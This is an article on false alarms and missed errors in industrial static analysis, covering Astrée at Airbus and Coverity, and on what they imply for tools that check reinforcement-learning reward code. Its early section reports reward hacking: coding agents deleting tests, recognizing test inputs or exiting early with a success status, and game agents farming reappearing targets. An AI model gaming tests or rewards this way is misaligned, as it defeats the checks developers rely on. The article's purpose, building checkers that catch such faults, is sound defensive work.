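# False alarms in industrial static analysis and what they imply for tools that check reinforcement learning rewards

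## Reward code, static checkers and the kinds of error they make

Static analysis uses one computer program to examine another without running it. In *Static Program Analysis*, Møller and Schwartzbach (2025) date its use in compilers to the early 1960s, when compilers needed facts about a program to make it faster. Engineers later used the same methods to find errors. A static analyzer built for this purpose reads source code and prints alarms, such as a warning that a divisor may be zero or that a variable may have no value yet. A false alarm is an alarm about an error that cannot occur in any real run. A missed error is a real error that the analyzer does not report.

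Airbus, Google, Facebook and the customers of the company Coverity have run static analyzers on large bodies of code for years, and engineers have published the results. Those results are relevant to reward code, a newer kind of program. In reinforcement learning, an AI system called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, and reward code is the program researchers write to compute that reward. A reward checker would be a static analyzer for reward code, warning researchers of errors before or during training. Møller and Schwartzbach remark that nobody will use a bug finder that reports many false positives. The industrial results help to show how many is too many, and how far the answer applies to people who write rewards.

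### What reward code does, and what happens when it is wrong

In robotics, reward code can be a few short functions. NVIDIA's *Custom Reward Functions*, a lesson on training a robot arm to reach a target position, has two. One returns the distance between the arm's end and the target, and the other turns that distance into a score that rises towards 1 as the arm gets closer. A separate configuration gives each function a weight, and the training program adds the weighted results into one number.

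For language models, the reward code is often a grader, a program that scores the model's answers. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) writes that a grader parses the output, extracts an answer, compares values, runs tests, enforces time limits and decides whether to give the reward. Graders for coding agents usually use hidden tests, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes. Developers take an old state of a public code repository and give the agent a description of a problem that someone has since fixed. They then run tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Passing these tests is an imperfect proxy for a correct fix. Agents have earned the reward by deleting the tests, writing code that recognizes the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status.

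Training makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned reward, including behavior that earned it only because of an error in the reward code. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward without doing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the best-known case, in which researchers used the score in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners as the reward. The score included points for knocking over targets, which reappeared after a while. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

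Ray measured how easily a search finds such a hole. He built a faulty math grader that accepted many wrong responses because the right number appeared somewhere before the final answer. He then ran a simple search that kept the response templates with the highest reward and varied them. By the last round the average reward was 0.967, while a stricter grader accepted only 15.4 percent of the responses. In a separate test, 94 of 100 random searches found an exploit within two queries. Ray planted the fault himself and drew the responses from a fixed pool, so the figures are weak evidence of how common such faults are in practice. They do show that a search can find an exploit using only the grader's rewards, without access to its source code.

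*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compares 58 studies of faulty graders and concludes that the damage an error does depends more on its structure than on its rate. In one study, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of the questions still reached 72 percent on a mathematics test, against 76 percent with clean rewards. In another, on arithmetic tasks, the grader wrongly rewarded answers that contained the trigger "python", and the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6 percent to 0.6 percent. The agent could learn to produce the trigger, which it could not do with a random error. Faults in code tend to be learnable because the same input sets them off every time, and this is the main reason to look for them before training starts.

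### Why no analyzer is free of both kinds of error

A tool can easily avoid either missed faults or false alarms. It misses nothing if it reports every line as faulty, and it raises no false alarms if it reports no lines. *Detecting Bugs in Safety-Critical Code*, an article in Dr. Dobb's, makes this point and adds that neither tool is useful. Avoiding both kinds of error is impossible in general because of Rice's theorem (1953). Put informally, the theorem states that every interesting question about what programs do is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly for all programs.

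The argument is short when the question is division by zero. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for it. Take any program P that contains no division, and write a second program that first runs P and then computes 1/0. The second program divides by zero exactly when P finishes. The perfect checker would therefore reveal, for every P, whether P ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this. An analyzer for general programs must therefore give up at least one of four properties:

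- it runs without human help;
- it always finishes;
- it misses no error of the kind it looks for;
- it raises no false alarm.

Programmers want a tool they can start and leave alone, so in practice analyzers have the first two properties but lack one or both of the others.

Møller and Schwartzbach prove that no analyzer can decide whether a program may fail, even if it only has to handle programs that always stop. Very short programs can be hard to check too. Until 2019, nobody knew whether a reward of 1/(x³ + y³ + z³ − 42) could divide by zero for integer inputs. That depends on whether three integers exist whose cubes add up to 42, which had been an open question since 1954. Such integers do exist, and finding them took over a million hours of computing.

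Such problems rarely arise in ordinary code, and analyzers can manage with approximation. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (Horváth, Kovács and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the choice this involves with a short program. The program sets a variable i to 0 if a condition a holds, and to 1 otherwise. Later it computes 5/i if a is false and 3/i if a is true. The choice is what information about i the analyzer should keep at the point where the first two branches meet again.

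The analyzer can record that i may be zero, because i was zero on one of the branches. It then raises a correct alarm at 3/i and a false alarm at 5/i, which the program reaches only when i is 1. This is called over-approximation because the analysis covers every real run and also some runs that cannot happen. Alternatively, the analyzer can record a zero only if i was zero on both branches. It then raises no alarm and misses the real error, which is called under-approximation. An analysis that follows each path through the program separately gets both lines right, but it takes more computation. The number of paths can double with every branch, so 20 branches in a row can give more than a million.

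Analyzers also miss errors in code they skip. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static analyzers for security, found 99 papers that discuss their tool's limits. Approximation was the most common limit, listed in 52 papers. Language features that the tool does not handle were listed in 29, and dynamic features, such as code that a program generates while it runs, in 21. If a checker treats a call it cannot follow as harmless, it raises no alarm for errors inside that call.

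An analyzer is sound if it misses no error of the kind it covers, under its stated assumptions. (For testing tools, "sound" has nearly the opposite meaning, that every reported error is real.) A sound analyzer over-approximates everywhere, which causes false alarms. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* describes Astrée as signaling all possible errors and occasionally also errors that cannot happen, for instance when the analysis leaves out assumptions about the program's environment. Many other analyzers deliberately give up soundness to reduce false alarms and run faster.

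### A robot reward with three terms

A short reward function for a robot that should carry an object to a goal can show a true alarm, a false alarm and a missed error side by side:

```python
def reward(distance_to_goal, speed, target_speed, touched):
    closeness = 1 / distance_to_goal
    pace = speed / target_speed
    bonus = 1.0 if touched else 0.0   # paid at every touch of the object
    return closeness + pace + bonus
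```

Suppose a reward checker searches this function for divisions by zero and terms that leave their permitted range, but does not read the environment's settings.

The alarm on **the first term** is correct, because the distance can be zero, for example when a training episode starts with the object already at the goal. In plain Python, the division then stops the program. NumPy, the numerical library that much of this code relies on, by default prints a warning and continues with an infinite value. According to *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, a page in the documentation of the reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, infinities and NaNs ("not a number", the result of operations such as infinity minus infinity) pass unnoticed from one calculation to the next until the whole model is corrupt. The error is realistic. In *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with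 Large Language Model* (2025), a language model wrote the reward functions, and their run-time errors were mainly improper divisions, such as division by zero. Adding a small constant to the divisor fixes the term.

**The second term** is safe, though it looks just as dangerous. The environment's settings keep `target_speed` between 0.5 and 2.0, but they are in another file, so the checker must allow for any value, including zero, and raises a false alarm. The scoring function for NVIDIA's robot arm has the same structure. It divides the distance by a parameter called `std`, whose value is not fixed in the file with the reward functions. The configuration in NVIDIA's *Evaluating the Results* sets it to 0.1. A researcher who gets such an alarm has to find and read the settings before dismissing it. Deciding whether an alarm is true and worth fixing is called triage. If a colleague later changes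 the settings to allow a target speed of zero, the same alarm becomes true.

**The third term** contains the worst error of the three, but the checker reports nothing because each reward is 0 or 1, well within range, and no operation can fail. The error is that the robot can collect the reward repeatedly by touching the object, drawing back and touching it again. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a touch at every second step earns 500 points from this term alone, even if the object never moves towards the goal. Dharna and colleagues describe similar behaviour in a StarCraft environment. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to their shields, some of which regenerate. The agents let the shields recover and shot them down again instead of destroying the units.

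There is a theory of such bonuses. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" of this kind to bonuses that are not potential-based. A potential-based bonus assigns a value Φ to every state of the environment and pays the difference when the agent moves from state s to state s′:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 1, any loop that ends where it began earns zero because the gains and losses cancel, whereas the touch bonus gives a point on every loop.

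A checker could look for bonuses that lack this form, but it would also report many harmless ones. For example, a walking robot may get a small reward for each step on which it stays upright, and that bonus is meant to be repeated. Telling harmful bonuses from harmless ones takes knowledge of the task and the environment. Dharna and colleagues draw the same lesson from CoastRunners, where circling kept earning points only because the targets came back and the track had a lagoon. A checker that is sound for division by zero can therefore still miss the error that ruins the training run.

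### Two rates that go by one name

On this small function the checker raised two alarms, one of them false, so half of its alarms were false. People often call that figure the false-positive rate. Statisticians use the same name for something else. Suppose a research group makes 1,000 changes to its reward code, 50 of them contain an error, and the checker raises at most one alarm per change (the counts are invented):

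| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change with an error | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Change without an error | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The *false-alarm share* is the number of false alarms divided by the number of all alarms, here 95/135, or 70 percent. The *clean-change alarm rate*, which statisticians call the false-positive rate, is the share of error-free changes on which the checker raises a false alarm, here 95/950, or 10 percent. Both describe the same tool in the same month. A researcher who reads the alarms experiences the false-alarm share, since seven in ten alarms waste her time.

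What connects the two is how common errors are. If a fraction p of changes contain an error, the checker catches a fraction d of those, and its clean-change alarm rate is f, then

false-alarm share = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + dp)

With the values from the table (p = 0.05, d = 0.8, f = 0.1), this gives 70 percent again. If half of all changes contained an error, the same checker would have a false-alarm share of 11 percent. If only one in a hundred did, the share would be 93 percent. The same tool can therefore look good in one group and hopeless in another because errors are more common in the first.

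Most published figures give the share of alarms that are false, even when they are called false-positive rates. *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026) gives a "false-positive rate" of 22.2 percent, which is the share of 360 sampled alarms that were false. The Dr. Dobb's article reports that users often accept a "false-positive rate" of 75 to 90 percent for serious flaws. That is conceivable as a share of alarms, but a tool that raised false alarms on 75 percent of correct code would come close to flagging every line. The survey of security analyzers found 43 papers that report precision, the share of alarms that are true, and only 9 that report the false-positive rate in the statistical sense, the share of correct code that is flagged. Calculating that rate requires knowing which code is free of errors, which nobody knows outside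 a labeled benchmark.

Other definitions are in use. Google counts an alarm as an "effective false positive" if developers take no positive action after seeing it, whether or not it was correct. École Normale Supérieure divides the number of false alarms by the number of operations in the program. One false alarm per 100 operations sounds low, but it means 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations.

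### The grader's own false positives

Work on language models adds to the confusion by also using "false positive" for graders, where "positive" means that the grader gives a reward. Gupta and Joshi define a grader's false-positive rate as the probability that a wrong response is rewarded, and its false-negative rate as the probability that a correct one is rejected. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4 percent of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the grader accepted 33.6 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of the correct ones.

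A reward checker examines the grader's code, and a "positive" is an alarm about that code. If Ray's faulty math grader rewards a wrong answer, that is a false positive of the grader, caused by a real error in its code. A checker that warns of the error has raised a true alarm, and one that doesn't has missed it. The errors behind the grader's false positives are therefore among those a reward checker is meant to find. The checker's own false positives are alarms about code that assigns rewards correctly.

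## Astrée at Airbus: proving the absence of run-time errors

Airbus engineers used the static analyzer Astrée to seek proof that the programs controlling an aircraft can never fail in certain ways while they run. This use leaves almost no room for false alarms. A team at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée in 2001, and the German company AbsInt has sold it since 2009. Astrée checks C programs for run-time errors, such as a division by zero, a result too large for its type, or an array index past the end of the array. The C standard leaves a program's behavior undefined after many of these errors, so the program may crash or continue with corrupt data.

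David Delmas and Jean Souyris, two Airbus engineers, published two papers about the work in 2007. *Astrée* follows the alarms on one large program from the first run to the last. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* explains why no false alarm could remain. They add that a program without run-time errors can still be unsafe, because it can compute the wrong thing without failing.

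Astrée works through a program roughly as a computer would, but with ranges in place of single values. If x lies between 0 and 10, then x + 1 lies between 1 and 11. At every operation that could fail, the analyzer raises an alarm if the ranges allow the failure. The ranges are over-approximations, which means they contain every value that can occur and often some that cannot.

### Why every alarm needed an answer

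Delmas and Souyris wanted to prove the absence of run-time errors, so any unexplained alarm would leave the proof incomplete. Someone who uses an analyzer only to find a few bugs can skip the alarms that look unpromising.

Engineers can close such a gap by hand. The alarm message gives a line of code, the chain of function calls that leads there, and the offending range. The engineer looks up the ranges of the variables on that line and traces them backwards through the program until one of them grows abruptly for no good reason. The cause is either a bug or a loss of precision in the analysis. Souyris and Delmas call this work time-consuming and error-prone. Their case for zero false alarms is therefore about safety as well as cost, because a proof that relies on hundreds of human judgments is unreliable if any one of them is wrong.

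One alarm can also hide another. Suppose X is an integer between 0 and 10:

```c
Y = 1 / X;
Z = 1 / X;
```

Both lines fail when X is 0, but Astrée raises an alarm only on the first. A C program's behavior after dividing by zero is unpredictable, so Astrée assumes that execution stops there. Under that assumption, only runs with X between 1 and 10 reach the second line, where the division is safe. An engineer who dismisses the first alarm therefore won't learn about the second error. If the engineer instead repairs the first line by skipping the division when X is 0, runs with X equal to 0 continue to the second line, and the next analysis raises an alarm there.

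The hidden error can look unrelated to the visible one. In another of their examples, a program writes to position i of a four-place array, although i can be as high as 10, and then divides by a variable that holds 1. The stray write may land on that variable and set it to 0. Astrée reports the write but not the division, because it cuts off the run at the bad write. Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues write in *Astrée* (2010), a paper by AbsInt and the tool's original developers, that the analyzer does this only after errors with unpredictable results. After an integer overflow, whose outcome is predictable on given hardware, it raises an alarm and continues with every possible outcome.

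### From 467 alarms to zero

The program in the 2007 case had about 200,000 lines of C and more than 10,000 global variables. It ran in an endless loop, reading the inputs, computing, writing the outputs, and waiting for the next clock tick. Airbus generated most of the code automatically from a higher-level specification. Each analysis took about six hours on a PC.

Before the first run, the engineers recoded some assembly functions in C and removed others. They replaced sine and cosine with stand-ins that return some value between −1 and 1, and declared a range for every input. They also capped the number of clock ticks at 3.6 million, which is ten hours of operation if a tick takes 10 milliseconds.

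The first run produced 467 alarms. Delmas and Souyris traced a group of them to a piece of code named SYNC, which moves an output gradually from one signal to another. For an input between about −5,000 and 6,700, Astrée computed an output range of −1 million to 1.4 million, about 200 times as wide. A later SYNC took this range as its input, and Astrée computed its output as the largest range that the number type allows. Astrée then reported possible overflows there and in the code that used the result.

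The cause was widening, a shortcut that analyzers need for loops. To find ranges that hold on every pass through a loop, an analyzer interprets the loop's body repeatedly until the ranges stop growing. That could take millions of rounds, so when a bound keeps moving, the analyzer pushes it far outwards in one jump. Astrée widened too often on SYNC, before the bounds could settle by themselves. No existing setting helped, so the Astrée team delivered a new version with an option to widen less often. The engineers used it to halve the frequency of widening, and 327 alarms remained.

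Many of these alarms came from one widely used function that interpolates between table entries. It divides by the difference between two neighboring entries, and Astrée warned that this difference might be zero. In the case the engineers examined, neighboring entries always differed by more than 1, so the alarm was false. Such an alarm can arise with a table whose entries are 0, 10 and 20. The lower entry of a neighboring pair is between 0 and 10, and the upper one is between 10 and 20. With only these two ranges, the analyzer has to allow for 10 − 10 = 0, although both real differences are 10.

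The engineers fixed this with partitioning. They inserted two directives (instructions to the analyzer, written into the source code) that made Astrée analyze this stretch separately for each possible position in the table. It now computed 10 − 0 for the first position and 20 − 10 for the second. This removed the alarms in the function and many in code that used its results, leaving eleven alarms.

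At least two of the eleven were true. One concerned a division that looks well protected, here in simplified form:

```c
if (a < 25 || b < 25)
    s = 9216.0;
else
    s = 460800.0 / (a + b);
```

Delmas and Souyris remark only that this is obviously not a false alarm. The alarm is real because a and b are volatile inputs, which something outside the program can change at any moment. The program reads them once for the test and again for the division, and both may have become zero in between. Copying each input into an ordinary variable and using the copies for both steps would remove the error. The other true alarm was about a constant too large for the variable that receives it. The C standard leaves the result to the compiler, and most compilers produce what the programmer intended.

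The engineers report reaching zero, but neither of their papers describes the last step. "Astrée: From Research to Industry" says that the number of alarms fell to zero, which would mean that Airbus also dealt with the true ones. "Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software" says that the number of false alarms fell to zero. Kästner and colleagues later described all 467 alarms as false, which cannot be right.

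More precise analysis removed 456 of the 467 alarms, so at least 97 percent of the first run's alarms were false. The engineers could tolerate this because two fixes removed all 456, and they did not have to triage 467 separate problems. Delmas and Souyris advise starting with alarms in functions that the program uses often and alarms that arise early in the flow of data, since removing them tends to remove others.

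### A program at the edge of the family

Astrée's developers built it for a family of cyclic control programs that compute an aircraft's responses from its sensors. The two engineers also tried it on a program at the boundary of that family, which converts messages from one format to another. This program does little arithmetic but handles many tables and data structures. Astrée still raised few false alarms, but the engineers ran out of options for dealing with one of them.

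The program has a table of 52 entries, each with a starting position and a count, which it uses to read a stretch of a second table. The second table has room for 8,192 items but holds real data only up to position 1,118. The rest contains a filler value that is not a valid item. Astrée calculated that the starting position was at most 1,117 and the count at most 342. Taken separately, these limits allow the program to read up to position 1,458, well into the filler. But a high starting position never occurs with a high count, and the program never reads past position 1,118.

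To exclude the impossible combinations, an analyzer must record facts about the two numbers together. An abstract domain is a kind of fact that an analyzer can record. The interval domain holds a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Astrée's octagon domain holds bounds on the sum or difference of two variables, which is what this case needs. The engineers partitioned the analysis over the 52 entries, and Astrée found the correct bound on the sum, but the alarm went away only after the developers improved how the octagon and interval domains exchange information.

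Both programs required work on the tool itself. Delmas and Souyris conclude that using such an analyzer requires a one-to-one relationship between customer and supplier. The customer must reveal the structure of its programs in detail, and the supplier must be ready to adapt the analyzer whenever a program change makes the results too imprecise.

### What made zero attainable

The control code was unusually easy to analyze. Because Airbus generated it from small library components, its loops and branches were short and local. Tasks ran in an order fixed in advance, and none could interrupt another. Astrée does not handle recursion (functions that call themselves) or memory that a program requests while it runs, but programs of this kind need neither.

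The declared input ranges supplied facts that the code does not contain. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a program that reads the position of an eight-position switch as an integer and stores it in a smaller type. Astrée warns that the value may not fit. Declaring that the input lies between 0 and 7 removes the alarm, just as a declared range for `target_speed` would have removed the false alarm in the robot reward. Astrée does not check these declarations, so a wrong one can hide a real error, and engineers must recheck them when the program or its surroundings change. Partitioning directives cannot hide errors in this way, because they only control where the analysis is more precise. In *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues reported in 2018 that tools at Airbus now generated the input ranges from formal design documents, so the ranges depended less on an engineer's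 memory.

Specialized domains did much of the remaining work, and digital filters show why general ones were not enough. A digital filter smooths a signal by combining recent inputs with its own recent outputs. An example from École Normale Supérieure computes each new output P as

P = 0.5·X − 0.7·E₀ + 0.4·E₁ + 1.5·S₀ − 0.7·S₁

where X is the current input, E₀ and E₁ are the two inputs before it, and S₀ and S₁ are the last two outputs. Intervals cannot bound this. If all the analyzer knows is that both earlier outputs lie between −M and M, the last two terms can add up to 1.5M + 0.7M = 2.2M. The range more than doubles on each pass, until the analyzer warns of an overflow.

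The real outputs do not grow like this, because two successive outputs depend on each other. Consider the quantity

q = S₀² − 1.5·S₀·S₁ + 0.7·S₁²

If the inputs are zero, the new output is 1.5·S₀ − 0.7·S₁. Substituting this for S₀ in q, and S₀ for S₁, gives 0.7q, so q shrinks by 30 percent at every step. Bounded inputs can add only a bounded amount, so q and the outputs stay bounded. The pairs of outputs for which q is below some limit form an ellipse, and Astrée has a domain for ellipses, which it uses to find that P in this example stays between −1327.05 and 1327.05. Souyris and Delmas credit the filter domain with removing all the false alarms caused by poor bounds on filter outputs.

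The developers learned which domains they needed by working through false alarms. Miné and Delmas (2015) recount in *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* that the team started with a simple interval analyzer and one program from the family. For each false alarm, they identified the fact the analyzer had missed, then added a domain for it or strengthened an existing one. Kästner and colleagues report that this kind of adaptation cut the false alarms on a 132,000-line avionics program from 1,200 to 11. École Normale Supérieure reports that in November 2003 Astrée proved the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines long, free of run-time errors. The analysis took an hour and 20 minutes and needed no human help. The team began extending the tool to the flight-control code of the larger A380 in January 2004, and Airbus applied it at the end of that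 year, a few months before the aircraft first flew.

The last condition was close support from the developers, combined with skill on the user's side. Delmas and Souyris stress that a "non-expert user from industry" could reach zero false alarms. Their companion paper adds that such a user must be comfortable reading code and know the principles behind the analyzer.

### Programs with several threads

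Later work on concurrent programs shows what happens when some of these conditions fail. A concurrent program has several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor and share memory. One thread may change a shared variable between two steps of another, and there are far too many possible orders to check one by one. AstréeA, an extension of Astrée, first analyzes each thread alone and records the values the thread writes to shared variables. It then reanalyzes every thread, allowing for the values the others may have written, and repeats this until no new values appear.

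Miné and Delmas applied AstréeA to several Airbus programs, all less critical than flight control:

| Program | Lines analyzed | Time per run | Alarms left | Analyzed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit information display | 2.1 million | 24 hours | 1,095 | researchers |
| Similar program for another aircraft | 1.9 million | 154 hours | 8,573 | an engineer |
| Later version of that program | 2.2 million | 160 hours | 10,735 | an engineer new to AstréeA |
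| Part of a maintenance program | 31,800 | 50 minutes | 865 | an engineer, with the developers' help |
| Part of a cockpit platform | 33,100 | 35 hours | 932 | an intern new to static analysis |

Miné and Delmas measure precision by the share of lines without an alarm, which is above 99.5 percent for each of the three large analyses. But even at ten minutes per alarm, an engineer would need about 1,800 hours, roughly a working year, to check 10,735 alarms.

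For programs of this kind, they accept a more modest goal of one alarm per 500 lines of hand-written code and one per 10,000 lines of generated code. They describe this goal as almost reached, which overstates their results. By their own figures, the first program has about one alarm per 125 hand-written lines and one per 5,000 generated lines. The later version of the second program has about one per 25 hand-written lines and one per 480 generated lines, missing both targets by a factor of about 20.

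Specialization explains much of the difference between these programs. An early analysis of the first one raised more than 12,000 alarms, which the developers reduced with new domains and some 2,300 directives. The second program received less of this work. Most of the remaining alarms in the maintenance program came not from threads but from text processing and pointer arithmetic, which are rare in flight-control code. Others came from custom code that coordinated two threads through a shared flag. Each thread accessed the common data only when the flag held its own value, then set the flag to the other thread's value. The scheme is correct on the single processor that Airbus used, but AstréeA could not prove it.

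Kästner and colleagues write that users rarely have to change the analyzer's settings as a program evolves, while Delmas and Souyris had warned that any change might make the analysis too imprecise. When the second program moved to its later version, the engineers had to adapt only about 5 percent of the directives, which supports the vendor's claim, but the number of alarms rose by a quarter.

### Industrial use since then

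AbsInt and the Airbus engineers describe the deployment differently. AbsInt's product page, *Fast and sound static analysis*, states that Airbus France has used Astrée in developing safety-critical software since 2003. Yet in 2009 Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, still listed proving the absence of run-time errors among the techniques Airbus was validating for future use. They did report almost no false alarms on generated control programs of 500,000 lines. By 2015, according to Miné and Delmas, Airbus was using the tool industrially on control programs of up to 650,000 lines.

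Even then, Airbus ran Astrée before certification, not as part of it. Aviation authorities can grant "certification credit" for a tool, which means they accept its results in place of some reviews or tests. Miné and Delmas expected Airbus to claim this credit for Astrée in the near future. Three years later, Brahmi and colleagues reported that authorities had granted it for other analyzers, such as those for memory use and running time. They still described Astrée as in use "prior to certification", so its proof added to the usual checks but had not yet replaced any.

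Most of the evidence from more recent years comes from sellers. AbsInt names customers in several industries, including Framatome, which uses Astrée for nuclear reactor controls, and Bosch, which bought a worldwide license after a pilot project in 2018. AbsInt credits that pilot with significant savings but gives no figures. It also cites outside support for Astrée's soundness, a 2020 finding by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that Astrée was one of only two tools to meet its criteria for sound analysis. The claim that Astrée can produce "exactly zero false alarms" rests on cases like the Airbus flight-control software, but the concurrent programs show that it can produce many false alarms on other software.

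*Building Scalable Safety Solutions for Embedded Systems* (Kästner, Mosman and Stewart, 2025) describes a package in which the controller maker New Eagle was offering Astrée in 2025 for programs that run on its control units. Developers draw these programs as diagrams and generate the C code automatically, so one of the conditions from Airbus also holds here. The tool's scope has also grown. *Software Integrity for Safety-Critical Applications* (Kästner, 2025) lists data races and deadlocks, two typical errors of concurrent programs, among the errors that Astrée detects in full.

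Astrée's developers are still working on the kinds of imprecision that Delmas and Souyris ran into in 2007. AbsInt's *Astrée and RuleChecker release 24.10* announced less drastic widening for octagons, and *Astrée and RuleChecker release 25.04* more precise octagons in loops and partitions.

Astrée examines C, but the aircraft runs machine code, and a faulty compiler could introduce errors that the C program does not have. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) reports that CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, has earned certification credit on a computer for ATR's regional aircraft. Proofs about the source code can now replace some tests of the machine code on that computer, which could make such proofs more valuable to aircraft makers. In 2018, Brahmi and colleagues named ATR's Multi-Function Computer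 as one of the next projects for a development process that includes Astrée, but AbsInt's announcement is about the compiler and is at most indirect evidence that Astrée is used there.

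## Coverity: selling a bug finder to developers who did not build it

Coverity's analyzer grew out of research by Dawson Engler's group at Stanford University, which had searched Linux and other large systems for errors. Engler and his former students began selling it in 2002, and by December 2009 about 700 customers had licensed it for more than a billion lines of code. Airbus had reached zero false alarms on one family of programs with Astrée, whose developers adapted the tool to those programs, but almost none of Coverity's customers would hand over source code, even to get a fault in the analyzer repaired. Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) describe what the company learned in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, and warn that lessons from a single product have obvious problems.

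### Giving up soundness

Coverity's analyzer follows paths through a program and looks for violations of rules such as "code that acquires a lock must later release it." Its developers wanted to find as many serious errors as possible with few false alarms and little setup, so they gave up soundness and did not try to prove that such errors were absent. The analyzer could therefore skip anything that produced many false alarms or was hard to analyze, such as an assembly statement, a function or an entire file. Airbus could not skip code because it needed a proof that covered the whole program.

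The developers could also concentrate on errors that are easy to recognize. One of their best checkers looks for code that contradicts itself, as in this simplified example from a Linux driver:

```c
if (!card)
    printk("error on card %d", card->contrnr);
```

The first line tests whether `card` is null, meaning it points to nothing. If it is, the second line uses it anyway. *A couple billion lines of code later*, a 2008 talk by Chou, Chelf and colleagues, reports 79 errors and 26 false alarms for this pattern, a false-alarm share of 25 percent. For the reverse pattern, where the code uses a pointer and tests it only afterwards, the talk reports 102 errors and 4 false alarms, a share of 4 percent. The checker needs no description of what the program should do, but it misses null pointers that the programmer never thought to test.

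This approach caused the analyzer to miss many errors. *Deploying Static Analysis* (Sheridan, 2012), a guide for companies that buy such tools, quotes an estimate by Coverity's analysis architect that the analyzer probably finds less than 20 percent of the bugs present. Chou and colleagues explain that misses tend to accumulate because users complain about false alarms, and each fix the developers make in response may also suppress some true alarms without anyone noticing. In the early research tool, one bug made the analysis ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months.

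Missed bugs did little commercial harm as long as customers didn't notice them, since most customers already had more alarms than they were willing to fix. But some potential customers planted errors in their code to see whether the analyzer would find them, and others checked whether it found a bug that had recently hurt them. Coverity lost one very large sale because the analyzer missed a division by zero, although it had found many other errors.

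### The sales trial

Coverity sold the analyzer through a free trial on the customer's own code. A salesperson and an engineer visited, and the engineer set up the tool on a program neither had seen before, often millions of lines long. In the early years they ran it in the morning and presented the results in the afternoon. Larger programs took two days or more. They had no time to pick out the good alarms, and the engineer had to explain any alarm someone in the room asked about.

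Coverity had trouble finding the code to check, because large programs have elaborate build procedures and customers refused to let outsiders change them. Its first method was to record the commands of a normal build and replay them with the analyzer in place of the compiler. On one customer's machine, the replay script misread a directory name and moved to the top of the file system, where the build's own clean-up command deleted everything. The customer asked why he had to reinstall Linux every time he ran the tool. Coverity then switched to starting the build itself and monitoring its calls to the operating system, so customers only had to type one extra word before their usual build command. Chou and colleagues think this was probably the crucial technical feature in the product's early success, and wonder whether it mattered more than the quality of the analysis.

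### How many false alarms customers accepted

Bessey and colleagues write that a false-alarm share above 30 percent easily causes problems, because people start to ignore the tool and true errors get lost among the false ones. For "stable" checkers they aimed below 20 percent, and when they had to choose between more bugs and fewer false alarms, they typically chose fewer false alarms. (Google later set a limit of 10 percent, on its own definition.)

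The first reports matter most. If about the first three are false, which can happen by chance even with a fairly accurate tool, people tend to dismiss the tool. A silly false alarm is worse than a subtle one, because users conclude that the whole tool is silly. It can also embarrass whoever argued for buying the tool, who often has opponents inside the company. Chou (2011), in *Static Analysis Tools in Industry*, describes how Coverity tried to prevent false alarms. Its developers ran a rough version of each new checker on open-source code, examined a sample of the alarms and removed the causes of the false ones. They repeated this until few false alarms remained, and discarded the checker if that never happened.

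Bessey and colleagues publish no data for either threshold, such as how many customers gave up on the analyzer or what share of false alarms those customers saw. Chou and colleagues add that some users, particularly security specialists, accept 70 percent or more false alarms, and that the limit may not hold when someone else screens the alarms first. Sheridan also gives 20 percent as a typical share and treats anything much higher as a sign of misconfiguration, user error or a bad checker. His figure is also a rule of thumb, and he draws on the Coverity team's writings, so it adds little independent support.

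Coverity's *Open Source Report* (2008) comes closest to measuring the share of false alarms. Across 250 open-source projects that the company analyzed for free, developers had marked 3,853 of 28,916 alarms as false, or 13.3 percent. But only a little over 120 of the projects had developers actively working on the alarms, and the calculation counts every unreviewed alarm as true, so the real share may have been much higher. The 9.7 percent that Coverity announced for open-source projects in 2012 may have the same flaw.

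The 2008 report also explains why an analyzer has to store its users' verdicts on past alarms. Suppose the first run raises 100 alarms, 10 of them false, and the developers fix the 90 true ones. The next run raises only the 10 false ones. Without a record of earlier verdicts, the tool would seem less accurate as developers fixed more of the bugs it found. Coverity kept the verdicts in a database and worked hard to reapply them when the surrounding code had changed.

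False alarms are still the most common complaint. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026), a review of research on security analyzers, found that over two-thirds of the papers it covered mentioned false alarms, nearly twice as many as mentioned the next most common complaint, poor output.

### When users call a true alarm false

At one trial, the analyzer raised alarms on code of this form:

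```c
unsigned p[4];
p[4] = 1;
```

The array has four elements, numbered 0 to 3, so the second line writes to memory outside the array. A programmer at the meeting insisted that the C standard allows writing one element past the end. The standard allows a program to compute that address, but not to write there. After a heated argument he said, "We'll have to agree to disagree." Bessey and colleagues report that this confusion came up every few months. They found that arguing with a customer reliably lost them the sale, so they tried to bring as many people as possible into the results meeting, hoping that a respected colleague would recognize the error.

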